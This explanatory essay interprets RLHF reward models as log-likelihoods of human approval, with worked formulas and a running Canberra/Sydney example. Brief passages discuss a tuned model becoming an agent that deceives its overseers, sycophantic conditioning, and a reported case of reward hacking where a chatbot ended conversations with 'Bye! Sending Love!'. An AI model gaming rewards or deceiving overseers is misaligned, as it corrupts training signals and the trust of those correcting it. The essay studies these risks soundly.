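# Reading a Bradley-Terry reward model as the log-likelihood of human approval

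## How pairwise votes become a reward and a tuned language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants, so that it produces texts people prefer. Raters compare texts in pairs. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each text a score, and developers then train the language model to produce texts with high scores. Most reward models use a statistical formula for paired contests that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. According to the online RLHF Book, RLHF is now one of several stages in making a chat model, alongside training on worked examples and on tasks with checkable answers.

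One way to read a text's score is as the logarithm of the probability that a rater approves of it. The tuned model's output probabilities would then represent a belief about which text somebody wrote, given that a rater approved it. This belief would be about raters' judgments, not the facts the text describes. Whether this reading is correct depends on what the score measures and how it changes the language model, and a few short formulas show both.

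### A language model as a distribution over texts

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the network outputs a probability for every possible next token. A program draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*). If the first token of a two-token answer has probability 0.5, and the second has probability 0.8 given the first, the answer has probability 0.4. A language model is therefore a probability distribution over texts, and π0(y|x) stands for the probability of answer y given prompt x.

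The subscript 0 marks the *base model*, which here means the language model before preference tuning. Engineers often reserve that name for a network trained only on raw text. In most RLHF work, developers fine-tune the network on example answers before collecting raters' votes, and π0 is that fine-tuned network.

One invented example is used throughout. Somebody asks a model for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra. The base model answers "Canberra" with probability 0.6 and "Sydney" with probability 0.4, and gives no other answer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar case to explain why developers tune models. A model should represent a misconception that half the population holds, but nobody wants it to assert that misconception in half of its answers. Preference tuning is supposed to select the better answers from those the base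 model can produce. In this example, however, the raters share the misconception and, when shown both answers, prefer "Sydney" 70% of the time.

### From votes to scores

Developers ask people to compare outputs rather than score them because Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people had trouble giving consistent fine-grained scores, while tests on synthetic tasks showed comparisons to be almost as useful. The format of the question varies. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Ziegler and colleagues had raters pick the best of four texts. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, and each ranking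 of nine yields 36 pairs. Those contractors agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, so any model of their votes has to predict probabilities rather than certainties.

The Bradley-Terry model supplies the probabilities. It assigns every item a positive strength, and an item's chance of winning a contest is its share of the two strengths combined. Writing each strength as exp(r), where r may be any real number, gives the form that reward models use:

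P(y preferred to y' | x) = exp(r(x,y)) / [exp(r(x,y)) + exp(r(x,y'))] = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y')), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Dividing the top and bottom of the first expression by exp(r(x,y)) gives the second. Solving for the difference in scores gives r(x,y) − r(x,y') = log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that raters prefer y. This difference is called the *log-odds* of the preference. Christiano and colleagues compared the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. A score difference of zero means an even split, a difference of 2.2 means y gets about 90% of votes, and no finite difference reaches 100%. For Sydney against Canberra, the difference is log(0.7/0.3) = 0.847.

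The formula is a fairly strong assumption about people. It requires the gaps between answers' scores to add up. If raters preferred "Sydney" to "Canberra" 70% of the time and "Canberra" to "Melbourne" 70% of the time, the model would predict that they prefer "Sydney" to "Melbourne" 84% of the time, whatever they actually did with that pair. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, worked out one set of conditions under which the formula holds. In their setup, each answer has a fixed true utility. The developer draws a rater at random from a population, and the rater adds a personal bias to each answer's utility and picks the answer with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal one), the Bradley-Terry formula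 holds exactly. A normal distribution would give a different formula, which Thurstone proposed in 1927. Christiano and colleagues adjusted the Bradley-Terry formula by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when one option is plainly better. This adjustment caps the predicted preference at 95%.

In practice the scores come from a network, usually a copy of the language model with a small added layer that outputs a single number. A network is necessary because each answer in a reward-modelling dataset is typically compared with only one other answer, once, so the network has to estimate the answer's score from features it shares with other answers. Sun and colleagues contrast this with a public leaderboard that compared 130 chat models more than 1.7 million times.

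For each vote the developers compute the loss

−log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)),

which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the current scores gave to the vote that the rater actually cast. Training lowers the average of this loss over all votes, and so finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. The invented case shows the loss at work. Suppose that the scores start out equal. Every vote then costs log 2 = 0.693. If the gap in favour of "Sydney" grows to 0.847, the 70% of votes for "Sydney" cost 0.357 each and the 30% for "Canberra" cost 1.204 each, for an average of 0.611. A gap of 2 would make the "Sydney" votes cheaper still, but the "Canberra" votes would cost so much that the average climbs to 0.727. The minimum lies at 0.847, where the predicted share of votes equals the actual one. Nothing in the procedure refers to where Australia's government sits.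 The loss depends on the votes alone.

The same formula remains standard: *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) still defines human preference by it.

### The constant that votes cannot fix

Both the formula and the loss contain scores only as differences. Add any number c(x) to the score of every answer to a prompt, and

[r(x,y) + c(x)] − [r(x,y') + c(x)] = r(x,y) − r(x,y').

Adding the same number to the scores of all answers to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the loss. The number may differ from prompt to prompt, since raters normally compare answers to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) notes the same invariance, and Rafailov and colleagues treat two reward functions as equivalent whenever they differ only by such a term. For the question about Australia, scores of 0 for "Canberra" and 0.847 for "Sydney" fit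 the votes perfectly, as do 5 and 5.847, or −1.204 and −0.357, which are the logarithms of 0.3 and 0.7.

Developers choose a zero point by convention. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) shifted its scores so that the human-written summaries in the dataset averaged zero, and the InstructGPT work did the same with the example answers its contractors had written. Such a shift moves all scores by the same amount, so it does not remove the arbitrary constant that training gives each prompt. Ziegler and colleagues also rescaled their scores to a variance of 1, which changes the gaps between scores. If a gap of 0.847 becomes 1.7, it is no longer the log-odds of a human vote.

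A single score on its own is therefore neither a probability nor the logarithm of one. Published descriptions are sometimes imprecise about this. Stiennon and colleagues describe their reward model as predicting the log-odds that a given summary "is the better one", without naming the summary it is better than. The *RLHF Book* goes further and describes reward models as outputting the probability that an input is "of high quality", although its own derivation a few paragraphs later makes the preference depend only on the difference between two scores. This shorthand does no harm to the engineering, but interpreting the reward as a log-probability of approval requires supplying the missing zero point and specifying which verdict the probability refers to.

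### From scores to a tuned model

With the reward model fixed, the developers turn to the language model. Simply maximising the score would be a mistake. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the best solution to that problem is a model that always produces the one top-scoring text. Even a flawless reward model would lead there. The usual remedy is a charge for departing from the base model. For each prompt, the developers look for the distribution π that maximises

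(expected value of r(x,y) when y comes from π) − β · KL(π ‖ π0).

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π0(y|x)) over answers drawn from π. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as π gives more probability to texts that the base model rarely produces. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty, and a smaller β lets the reward move the model further. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model from collapsing onto a single kind of output and keeps its texts close to those the reward model was trained on. The objective appears in the same form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

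This maximisation has an exact solution, which Ziegler and colleagues stated for language models in 2019:

π*(y|x) = π0(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is the sum of π0(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) over all possible answers. The formula multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the score, then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short and belongs with the argument for reading the formula as a belief. *Tuned distribution* will mean π*, the ideal solution, and *tuned model* will mean the network that a real training run produces.

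The free constant cancels here too, because adding c(x) to every score multiplies both every term and Z(x) by exp(c(x)/β). Any of the three pairs of scores for Australia will therefore do. The pair −1.204 and −0.357 makes the arithmetic easiest at β = 1, because the exponentials are 0.3 and 0.7. Multiplying these by the original model's probabilities gives 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for "Canberra" and 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 for "Sydney". The total is 0.46, so tuning raises the probability of "Sydney", the wrong answer, from 0.4 to 0.28/0.46 = 0.609.

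A direct check confirms that 0.609 is the best compromise. The figures below use scores of 0 for "Canberra" and 0.847 for "Sydney", with β = 1.

| Probability of "Sydney" | Expected reward | KL divergence from base model | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.400 (the base model) | 0.339 | 0.000 | 0.339 |
| 0.609 (the tuned distribution) | 0.516 | 0.088 | 0.427 |
| 0.700 (the raters' split) | 0.593 | 0.184 | 0.409 |
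| 1.000 (always "Sydney") | 0.847 | 0.916 | −0.069 |

The tuned distribution combines the raters' 70 to 30 split with the base model's prior leaning towards "Canberra", so it does not match the split itself. With the same votes, a base model with a different leaning would have produced a different tuned distribution.

Rafailov and colleagues' method, direct preference optimization (DPO), inverts the formula to fit the language model to the votes without a separate reward network. If π* is known, the reward gap between two answers is β times the difference between their values of log(π*(y|x)/π0(y|x)). For "Sydney" and "Canberra" these values are 0.420 and −0.427, and the difference is again 0.847. Both methods have the same ideal solution, so the question of what the tuned probabilities mean applies to both.

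### Credence, likelihood and Bayes' rule

A *credence* is a degree of belief that obeys the rules of probability and concerns some definite proposition or event. A forecaster with a credence of 0.3 in rain tomorrow has to give 0.7 to its staying dry. Evidence changes credences by *conditioning*: on learning that E is true, one replaces the credence in a hypothesis H by the probability of H given E. Bayes' rule gives the value:

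P(H | E) = P(H) · P(E | H) / P(E).

P(H) is the prior, the credence in the hypothesis before the evidence. P(E | H) is the *likelihood*, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(E) is the total probability of the evidence, the sum of prior times likelihood over all the competing hypotheses.

Suppose that two clerks write all the letters in an office, Ann 60% of them and Ben 40%. Ann uses green ink for 30% of her letters and Ben for 70% of his. If an unsigned letter is in green ink, the credence that Ben wrote it should be 0.4 × 0.7 divided by (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3), which is 0.28/0.46, or about 0.609. The likelihoods 0.7 and 0.3 add up to one only by coincidence, because they are probabilities of the same evidence under different hypotheses. If both clerks used green ink a tenth as often, at 0.07 and 0.03, the credence in Ben would be the same. A common factor in the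 likelihoods cancels in Bayes' rule, much as a common constant added to the scores cancels in the tuned distribution.

In the office example, 0.609 is clearly a credence that Ben wrote this letter, and it is clear what the evidence was. The tuned distribution reaches the same number by the same multiplication and division, but the construction guarantees only that an ideally tuned model would answer "Sydney" in about 61% of draws. This leaves open whether the model's 0.609 is a belief at all and, if it is, whether it is about the capital of Australia or only about what a rater would approve.

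## The view that a tuned model is a belief conditioned on approval

According to the *approval reading*, tuning a model on raters' votes is the same kind of inference as working out who wrote the letter in green ink. The base model's probabilities are a prior belief about which text follows the prompt. The reward measures how likely a rater is to approve each text, and the tuned model's probabilities are the updated belief after learning that a rater approved the text. The *approval event* is the rater's verdict, whatever exactly that is.

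### Training as approximate Bayesian inference

The best support for this reading is a proof by Korbak and colleagues that maximising reward minus penalty is the same task as bringing the model as close as possible to π*. Write J(π) for the quantity that training maximises on a prompt x:

J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β · E[log π(y|x) − log π0(y|x)].

Both averages run over answers y drawn from π, and the second is the KL divergence from the base model. Taking the logarithm of the formula for π* gives

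log π*(y|x) = log π0(y|x) + r(x,y)/β − log Z(x),

and solving this for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β · [log π*(y|x) − log π0(y|x) + log Z(x)].

When this expression replaces r in J(π), the terms in log π0 cancel, which leaves

J(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · E[log π(y|x) − log π*(y|x)] = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

Z(x) depends on the base model and the reward but not on π, so training cannot change it. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. J therefore has a single maximum, at π = π*, and any other model scores lower by β times its divergence from π*. In the Australian example with scores of 0 and 0.847 and β = 1, log Z is log(0.6 + 0.4 × 2.333) = 0.427, the best value in the earlier table. A model that copied the raters' 70 to 30 split would have a divergence of 0.018 from π*, which lowers J to the 0.409 shown in the table.

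Statisticians often face a posterior that they can write down but cannot compute, because the normalising sum has too many terms. Z(x) is a sum over every possible text. *Variational inference* deals with this by searching a family of manageable distributions for the one with the smallest KL divergence to the posterior. The distributions that a network can produce under different settings of its weights form such a family. Suppose that β = 1 and that exp(r(x,y)) is the probability of some event E given the text y. Z(x) is then the total probability of E when the text comes from the base model, and the identity becomes

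J(π) = log P(E | x) − KL(π ‖ posterior given E).

J never exceeds log P(E | x), so statisticians call it the evidence lower bound. With scores of −1.204 and −0.357, Z is 0.46, the chance that a rater approves an answer drawn from the base model. On this account, the KL penalty brings the prior into the calculation, and a developer who dropped it would no longer be doing inference.

Korbak and colleagues add an empirical argument. Reward maximisation fails without the penalty, but generative distributional control, which minimises a divergence from a target distribution without maximising any reward, performs comparably to penalised reinforcement learning. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because it matches a target distribution, and that reward maximisation is another description that happens to fit. The comparison gives a reason to treat π* as the goal of training, but it does not show that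 π* is a belief, because a target distribution can equally be a designer's specification of the output she wants.

Separating the target from the method of reaching it also lets the tuned probabilities be interpreted as frequencies among approved texts. The simplest way to sample from a posterior is to draw texts from the base model and discard those that raters don't approve. Suppose raters approve "Canberra" 30% of the time and "Sydney" 70% of the time. Of 1,000 draws, about 600 are "Canberra", of which 180 pass, and 400 are "Sydney", of which 280 pass. "Sydney" therefore makes up 280 of the 460 remaining texts, or 60.9%. An ideally tuned model produces "Sydney" at the same rate without filtering.

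### What counts as the evidence

The derivation works for any event whose probability given the text is proportional to exp(r(x,y)/β). In the body of their paper, Korbak and colleagues use as evidence the assumption that the language model is optimal for the reward r, rather than a rater's approval. Their appendix introduces a yes-or-no variable that equals 1 "if a certain LM π is optimal", and defines its probability given a text as exp(r). Since no probability exceeds 1, they have to assume that r is never positive. This approach comes from *control as inference*, a framework that turns choosing well into an inference problem by assuming that the choice is optimal and working out what it must have been.

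The assumption that the model is optimal is an odd kind of evidence, because nobody observes it and its probability given a particular text is set by definition. The appendix gives a more concrete example, in which r is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive and the posterior is the distribution of texts given that they are inoffensive. The reward in that example is a log-probability from the start, but a reward model fitted to pairwise votes provides only differences between scores. The paper takes the fitting of the reward model as given.

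The approval reading fills this gap by putting a verdict in place of optimality. Pandey, Nandwani and colleagues (2024), in *BRAIn*, a paper from IBM Research, worked out a version for Bradley-Terry rewards. They define a yes-or-no variable G, which equals 1 when an answer is good. Pandey and colleagues use the probability that an answer is good as a "proxy" for its Bradley-Terry strength, exp(r), so for any two answers to the same prompt

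P(G=1 | x,y) / P(G=1 | x,y') = exp(r(x,y) − r(x,y')).

Bayes' rule requires nothing beyond these ratios, so multiplying by the base model's probabilities and normalising yields π* exactly, at β = 1.

The constant that votes cannot determine is therefore harmless here, and we do not need to know how often raters approve of anything. The reading requires only that some constant keep every probability at or below 1, which is possible whenever the scores for a prompt have an upper limit.

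The word "proxy" introduces the assumption. The votes show that raters who see both answers choose "Sydney" over "Canberra" by 7 to 3, but not that raters who see one answer at a time would approve "Sydney" 7/3 times as often. The conference slides for IBM Research's *BRAIn* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2024) label exp(r) "Probability that the output y is good for x", with "(under certain assumptions)" underneath. In the paper, these assumptions are that the votes follow the Bradley-Terry formula and that an answer's strength is proportional to its probability of being good. Someone who thinks r is the log-odds that a rater would approve an answer seen alone, not the log-probability, will reject the second assumption.

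The match also depends on β. Pandey and colleagues guarantee it by using one constant both to scale the scores in the vote formula and to set the penalty. Developers who fit the reward model in the usual way and then choose β separately get the match only at β = 1. At β = 0.5, each answer's factor is the square of its approval probability, as if two raters had independently approved it, and "Sydney" rises to 0.784.

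Pandey and colleagues also trained models to match the posterior directly. On a dataset of dialogues rated for helpfulness and harmlessness, a separate language model judged their model's answers better than the reference answers 74% of the time, against 67% for a model trained with DPO. The posterior is therefore a workable training target, but the comparison has no bearing on whether it is a belief, since DPO aims at the same ideal distribution. Much of the gain came from a technique for reducing random noise in the training updates. When they removed its normalising step, the share of answers that the training reward model scored above the reference fell from 95% to 59%.

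### The argument in premises

With the verdict in place, the whole argument is short.

1. The base model's probability π0(y|x) is a credence that y is the text that follows x.
2. Among answers to the same prompt, the probability that a rater approves y is proportional to exp(r(x,y)/β).
3. Training brings the model to π*.
4. Therefore the tuned model's probability for y is a credence that y is the text that follows x, given that a rater approves it: P(y | x, approval).

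The conclusion follows by Bayes' rule, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise.

The premise about the base model rests on the pretraining loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. This loss is lowest on average when the network's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, for the same reason that the loss on votes is lowest when the predicted share of votes equals the actual one. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) extend this idea by describing the language model as a predictor of the world seen through a "camera", which is the whole process by which events lead people to write things and developers collect some of those writings as training data. They treat this as one hypothesis among several, since a network with the same outputs might instead be a loose collection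 of heuristics or an agent with goals of its own.

In RLHF, π0 has usually had further training on example answers, so its 0.6 for "Canberra" would be a credence about how the writers of those examples would answer. Hubinger and colleagues think that such fine-tuning is mostly harmless because it continues the same prediction task. They make an exception for examples that the model wrote itself or that someone selected by a criterion other than how well they represent the world. The view depends on π0 being a credence. If π0 is only a convenient starting distribution, multiplying it by approval probabilities only reweights it, and the arithmetic alone does not make the result a belief.

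Developers could make the premise about approval true by design. In *Interactions with other approaches*, a forum version of part of their paper, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues suggest asking people to estimate the probability that an output has some yes-or-no property, and using the logarithm of that estimate as the reward. The reward would then be a log-probability of a stated event rather than a proxy. Where this is impractical, they recommend at least bounding the reward, which limits how far the evidence can move the model from its prior. Ordinary RLHF uses pairwise votes and relies on the assumption that Pandey and colleagues spelled out.

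The algebra shows where the maximum is, but not whether a real training run reaches it. In his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) distinguishes the claim that RLHF implements conditioning in the limit from the stronger claim that the models people actually train are best seen as conditional models. The proof supports only the claim about the limit.

### A belief about texts and verdicts

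Suppose all the premises hold. Once the prompt is fixed, the calculation has two variables, a text and a rater's verdict on it. Whether Canberra is the capital of Australia is not one of them. The tuned model's 0.609 is therefore a credence that the text reads "Sydney", given that a rater approved the text.

Facts can still affect the probability of "Canberra". The base model leans towards "Canberra" because many of the people who wrote its training data knew the capital. In the update from π0 to π*, facts matter only through their effect on the verdict. Suppose that the developers hire raters who know Australia and who approve "Canberra" 90% of the time and "Sydney" 10% of the time. The posterior for "Canberra" is then 0.6 × 0.9 divided by (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1), or 0.931, compared with 0.391 for the misinformed raters, although Australia is the same in both cases. Conversely, if the government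 moved to Sydney while the training texts and the votes stayed the same, the tuned distribution would not change.

Hubinger and colleagues draw the same distinction for predictive models in general. They use an example from an earlier report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, in which a camera watches a diamond in a vault. A model that predicts camera images can be conditioned on the camera showing a diamond, but not on the diamond being there, because a thief might have placed a picture in front of the lens. They call conditioning on what the camera shows an *observation conditional*, and conditioning on a rater's approval is the same kind of operation. Approval is informative about facts to the extent that raters approve only what is true, just as the image is informative to the extent that nobody has tampered with the camera.

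A tuned model may still have beliefs about facts, because a network that predicts text well may have internal states that correspond to things in the world, including which city is the capital. According to Hubinger and colleagues, conditioning on an observation also changes what the model infers about the world. Given that a rater approved "Sydney", a sophisticated predictor could infer that the rater was badly informed. Its output would still give "Sydney" 61%, even if its internal states left no doubt that the capital is Canberra. The claim about subject matter concerns the output probabilities, and it is a reason not to read them directly as the model's confidence in what the text asserts.

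Korbak, who favours the conditioning view, reaches a compatible conclusion about honesty. He writes that RLHF exposes a model to its own errors and penalises them, but its objective does not explicitly reward estimates of uncertainty that match how often the model is wrong. He suggests that fixing this might require feedback on a whole distribution of answers, because a reward for one text at a time cannot reflect how the model spreads its probability across answers.

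### The RLHF conditioning hypothesis

The argument so far concerns an ideal distribution. Hubinger and colleagues call the corresponding claim about real networks the *RLHF conditioning hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that RLHF is well modelled as producing a predictive model that implements a particular conditional of the pretrained distribution, rather than, for example, some sort of agent. They call it "plausible, but uncertain".

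They became interested in it because a prompt can condition a model only on an exact sequence of words. Users often want to condition on something less direct, such as the existence of some text that meets a certain standard, without knowing what the text would be. A reward can express that standard, and training the model against the reward can condition it on the standard being met.

The question is urgent because it affects safety. If the tuned network is a predictor, developers can ask what it is predicting and steer it towards predicting something they trust, such as the work of careful human researchers. If the network is an agent that pursues high reward, changing the condition gives no assurance, because the agent may keep pursuing its objective and may deceive its overseers while doing so. The two could behave identically throughout training. On the conditioning view, the tuned model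 is still a predictor, and whatever made the base model safe to use might survive the tuning.

Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways tuning might turn a predictor into an agent. First, a network that predicts people needs machinery for planning, because people plan. Training for helpfulness might keep that machinery and remove everything else involved in predicting a helpful person, until the planning directly determines what the network does. Second, a tuned network has to store its condition in its weights, whereas a prompted model gets it from the prompt. If the condition is complicated, an agent with a simple goal that works out what earns reward may be more compact, and training may favour it. Hubinger and colleagues think the hypothesis is more likely to hold if the outcome of training depends heavily on its starting point, which is a predictor. Mixing in further pretraining or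 using a KL penalty should help keep the predictor intact. They argue that if the theorem of Korbak and colleagues holds in practice, a KL penalty would be an effective way to make the hypothesis true.

Even then, developers might not know which condition they had imposed. A model trained to be helpful could have the condition "This is a very helpful AI", or "This is an AI pretending to be helpful", or simply that the text is helpful. Hubinger and colleagues compare two rewards for a model that predicts camera images. A reward of 1 for images that contain a cat and 0 for all others corresponds to the condition that there is a cat in the frame. (Strictly, this holds only as β approaches zero. At β = 1 the reward makes each cat image 2.7 times as probable relative to the others.) A reward based on how beautiful people find the images doesn't correspond to such a clear condition. The model might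 condition on the world being more beautiful, on this particular rater's tastes, or on the images coming from a sycophant who wants the rater's approval. Models that fit any of these descriptions can receive equally high reward during training and still behave differently on new prompts. The approval reading can pick out one condition, the rater's verdict, because it describes π*, which the formula defines for every prompt. A network trained on a limited set of prompts may generalize differently.

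Korbak gives two further reasons for preferring the conditioning view. First, nobody can be sure that the reward is right, and a prior drawn from human writing contains much implicit information about what people want, so staying near it limits the damage a faulty reward can do. Someone who regards the model as a decision-maker will answer that it is better to correct the reward. Second, conditioning can be repeated, with one stage's posterior serving as the next stage's prior. Suppose the misinformed panel's approval has already lowered the credence in "Canberra" from 0.6 to 0.391, and the informed panel then approves the answer too. If the two verdicts are independent given the text, the credence rises to (0.18 × 0.9) / (0.18 × 0.9 + 0.28 × 0.1) = 0.853. Korbak describes prompting, fine-tuning and RLHF as layers that add evidence about human preferences in this way.

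His thesis also describes a method that makes the approval event explicit. In *conditional training*, a scoring program labels pieces of the pretraining text as good or bad, the network learns to predict text together with its label, and users later sample from it conditioned on the "good" label. The network learns directly from examples how probable a text is given a favourable verdict, without an exponentiated reward or β. But because the verdict comes from the scoring program, whether the result reflects human approval depends on that program.

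Recent work keeps only parts of this picture. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) treats alignment as learning a probability distribution from pairwise preferences, without starting from reward maximisation. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) assumes that the reward equals an answer's "acceptability" and proves that tuning shifts probability towards more acceptable answers, so that the tuned model is at least as likely as the base model to exceed any given threshold of acceptability. This differs from conditioning on an acceptable verdict, because tuning weights each answer by the exponential of its acceptability, whereas Bayes' rule would weight it by the probability of the verdict. Anthropic, in a post on what it calls the persona selection model, describes pretrained language models as predictors that can simulate many characters, including the AI assistant. That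 account shares the approval reading's premise about the base model, but it conditions on who is speaking rather than on a rater's opinion of the text.

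## The view that the reward must first be converted into a probability

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, agree with the approval reading that tuning should produce the distribution of texts given that the text is good. They reject the reward it uses because pairwise votes supply log-odds and Bayes' rule requires a probability. A developer therefore has to convert the scores before training on them. If Wang and colleagues are right, 0.609 is the wrong credence in "Sydney" for the verdict that the text is good.

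### Deriving the converted reward

Wang and colleagues, like Pandey and colleagues, write G=1 for the verdict that an answer is good. They want the tuned model to match

target(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x) · P(G=1 | x,y)^(1/β),

which is Bayes' rule itself at β = 1 and a strengthened or weakened version of it at other values. Now suppose that the developers train on some reward u(x,y) instead of r(x,y). The ideal result is proportional to π0(y|x) · exp(u(x,y)/β). The two expressions agree if exp(u) equals the probability that the answer is good, so the reward has to be

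u(x,y) = log P(G=1 | x,y).

The way to obtain this probability depends on the kind of label the raters gave. In the simpler case, a rater sees one answer at a time and marks it good or bad. Suppose raters mark "Sydney" as good 70% of the time and "Canberra" 30% of the time. A classifier trained on these labels learns a score r for each answer such that σ(r) matches the share of good marks. The scores are 0.847 and −0.847, the log-odds of approval. They contain no free constant, because adding 5 to both would predict approval rates of 99.7% and 98.5%, which do not match the labels. The correct reward is log σ(r), the logarithm of the approval rate, which gives "Sydney" the same probability as before, 0.609 at β = 1. Training on r itself would instead multiply the base model's probabilities by the odds of approval, 7/3 and 3/7, and give "Sydney" a probability of 0.784.

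In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier of this kind on conversations with Meta's chatbot to predict whether a user would react to an answer with a heart emoji. This approval event is explicit and concerns a single text, but it is narrow and mainly reflects a positive tone. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, so the researchers raised the share to 10% in the training data. This multiplies the predicted odds of a heart by about 111 for every answer. An answer with a true 0.1% chance of a heart gets a predicted chance of 10%, and an answer with a true 1% chance gets 53%. The ratio between them falls from 10 to 5.3, so conditioning on a heart would require undoing the adjustment first. Han and colleagues did not need to, because they used the classifier to compare models and as one term in a weighted reward. The heaviest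 weighting they tried raised the rate of hearts among real users by 28%. That weighting could also lead to *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score without giving better answers. Their model learned to end conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

If log σ were also applied to pairwise scores, the result would depend on the additive constant that votes don't determine. For example, three equivalent pairs of scores for "Canberra" and "Sydney" are 0 and 0.847, 5 and 5.847, and −1.204 and −0.357. Using log σ(r) as the reward at β = 1 would give "Sydney" a probability of 0.483, 0.401 and 0.543 respectively. Training on the raw scores avoids this problem but leaves open how the scores relate to whether an answer is good.

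Wang and colleagues solve both problems by choosing a definition of "good". They pick a reference text y_ref for each prompt and count an answer as good if a rater would prefer it to the reference. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the missing probability directly, as σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y_ref)), and the constant cancels inside the brackets. Their theorem follows: if the formula describes the raters correctly, the reward that makes π* equal to the target is

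u(x,y) = log σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y_ref)).

They call this the log-sigmoid-centred transformation. Centring means subtracting the reference's score.

### Odds are not probabilities

If p is the probability that a rater prefers an answer to the reference, then exp(r(x,y) − r(x,y_ref)) = p/(1 − p). Training on the raw reward therefore multiplies the base model's probability by the odds of winning, whereas Bayes' rule multiplies it by the probability of winning. For an answer that beats the reference 1% of the time, the two are almost the same, at 0.0101 and 0.01. For an answer that wins half the time, the odds are twice the probability, and at 99% they are a hundred times as large. Using the raw reward is therefore a good approximation only for answers far worse than the reference.

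Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with two very good answers, one of which beats the reference 99% of the time and the other 99.9%. With the raw reward at β = 1, tuning multiplies the ratio of the better answer's probability to the other's by 999/99, or about 10. With the converted reward, it multiplies that ratio by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. If the reference is already good, people would hardly notice the difference between the two answers, and a reward model is unlikely to measure it reliably. Tuning with the raw reward still changes the model a lot because of that difference.

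In the Australian example, converting the reward into a probability requires a reference answer. If the reference is "Canberra", then "Sydney" wins with probability 0.7 and "Canberra" with probability 0.5. The posterior for "Sydney" is 0.4 × 0.7 divided by (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.5), or 0.483. If the reference is "Sydney", the probabilities are 0.5 for "Sydney" and 0.3 for "Canberra", and the posterior for "Sydney" is 0.526. The table adds two invented references, one very weak and one very strong.

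| Reference text | Chance that "Sydney" beats it | Chance that "Canberra" beats it | Tuned probability of "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A very weak answer | 0.990 | 0.977 | 0.403 |
| "Canberra" | 0.700 | 0.500 | 0.483 |
| "Sydney" | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.526 |
| A very strong answer | 0.010 | 0.0043 | 0.607 |
| None (raw reward) | – | – | 0.609 |

The votes and the base model are the same in every row. The credences differ because they are conditioned on different events. Almost any text beats a very weak reference, so learning that a text did so is little evidence about which text it was, and the posterior stays close to the base model's 0.4. Beating a very strong reference is much stronger evidence, and the posterior approaches the raw reward's 0.609 as the reference improves.

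This makes the disagreement with Pandey and colleagues narrower than it first appears. Their assumption that exp(r) is proportional to the probability of being good is nearly true if "good" means better than a text that almost nothing beats. It is false if the comparison text is of ordinary quality, and the raw reward then overstates the evidence for the highest-scoring texts.

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, because any increasing transformation of the true reward leaves the best answer unchanged. The right order is enough for a developer who samples several answers and keeps the top one, but under a KL penalty the size of the gaps between rewards determines how far the model moves. Every reward in the table ranks "Sydney" above "Canberra", yet the tuned probabilities range from 0.403 to 0.609.

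### Several criteria at once

Developers often want answers that are both helpful and harmless, and train a separate reward model for each property. They usually add the two scores, perhaps with weights. Wang and colleagues show that this lets a very high score on one property make up for a poor score on the other. In their example, one answer beats the reference 90% of the time on each property. Another wins only 45% of the time on the first property but 99% of the time on the second. The products of the odds are 9 × 9 = 81 and 0.818 × 99 = 81, so the raw scores of the two answers have the same sum.

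If judgements of the two properties are independent, the chance of winning on both is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the balanced answer and 0.45 × 0.99 = 0.446 for the lopsided one. Adding the converted rewards multiplies these probabilities, because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product. The tuned model then favours the balanced answer by a factor of about 1.8, relative to the base model. In general, the sum

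u(x,y) = Σ log σ(r_i(x,y) − r_i(x,y_ref,i))

is the log-probability that the answer is good in every respect, where i runs over the properties and each property has its own reference.

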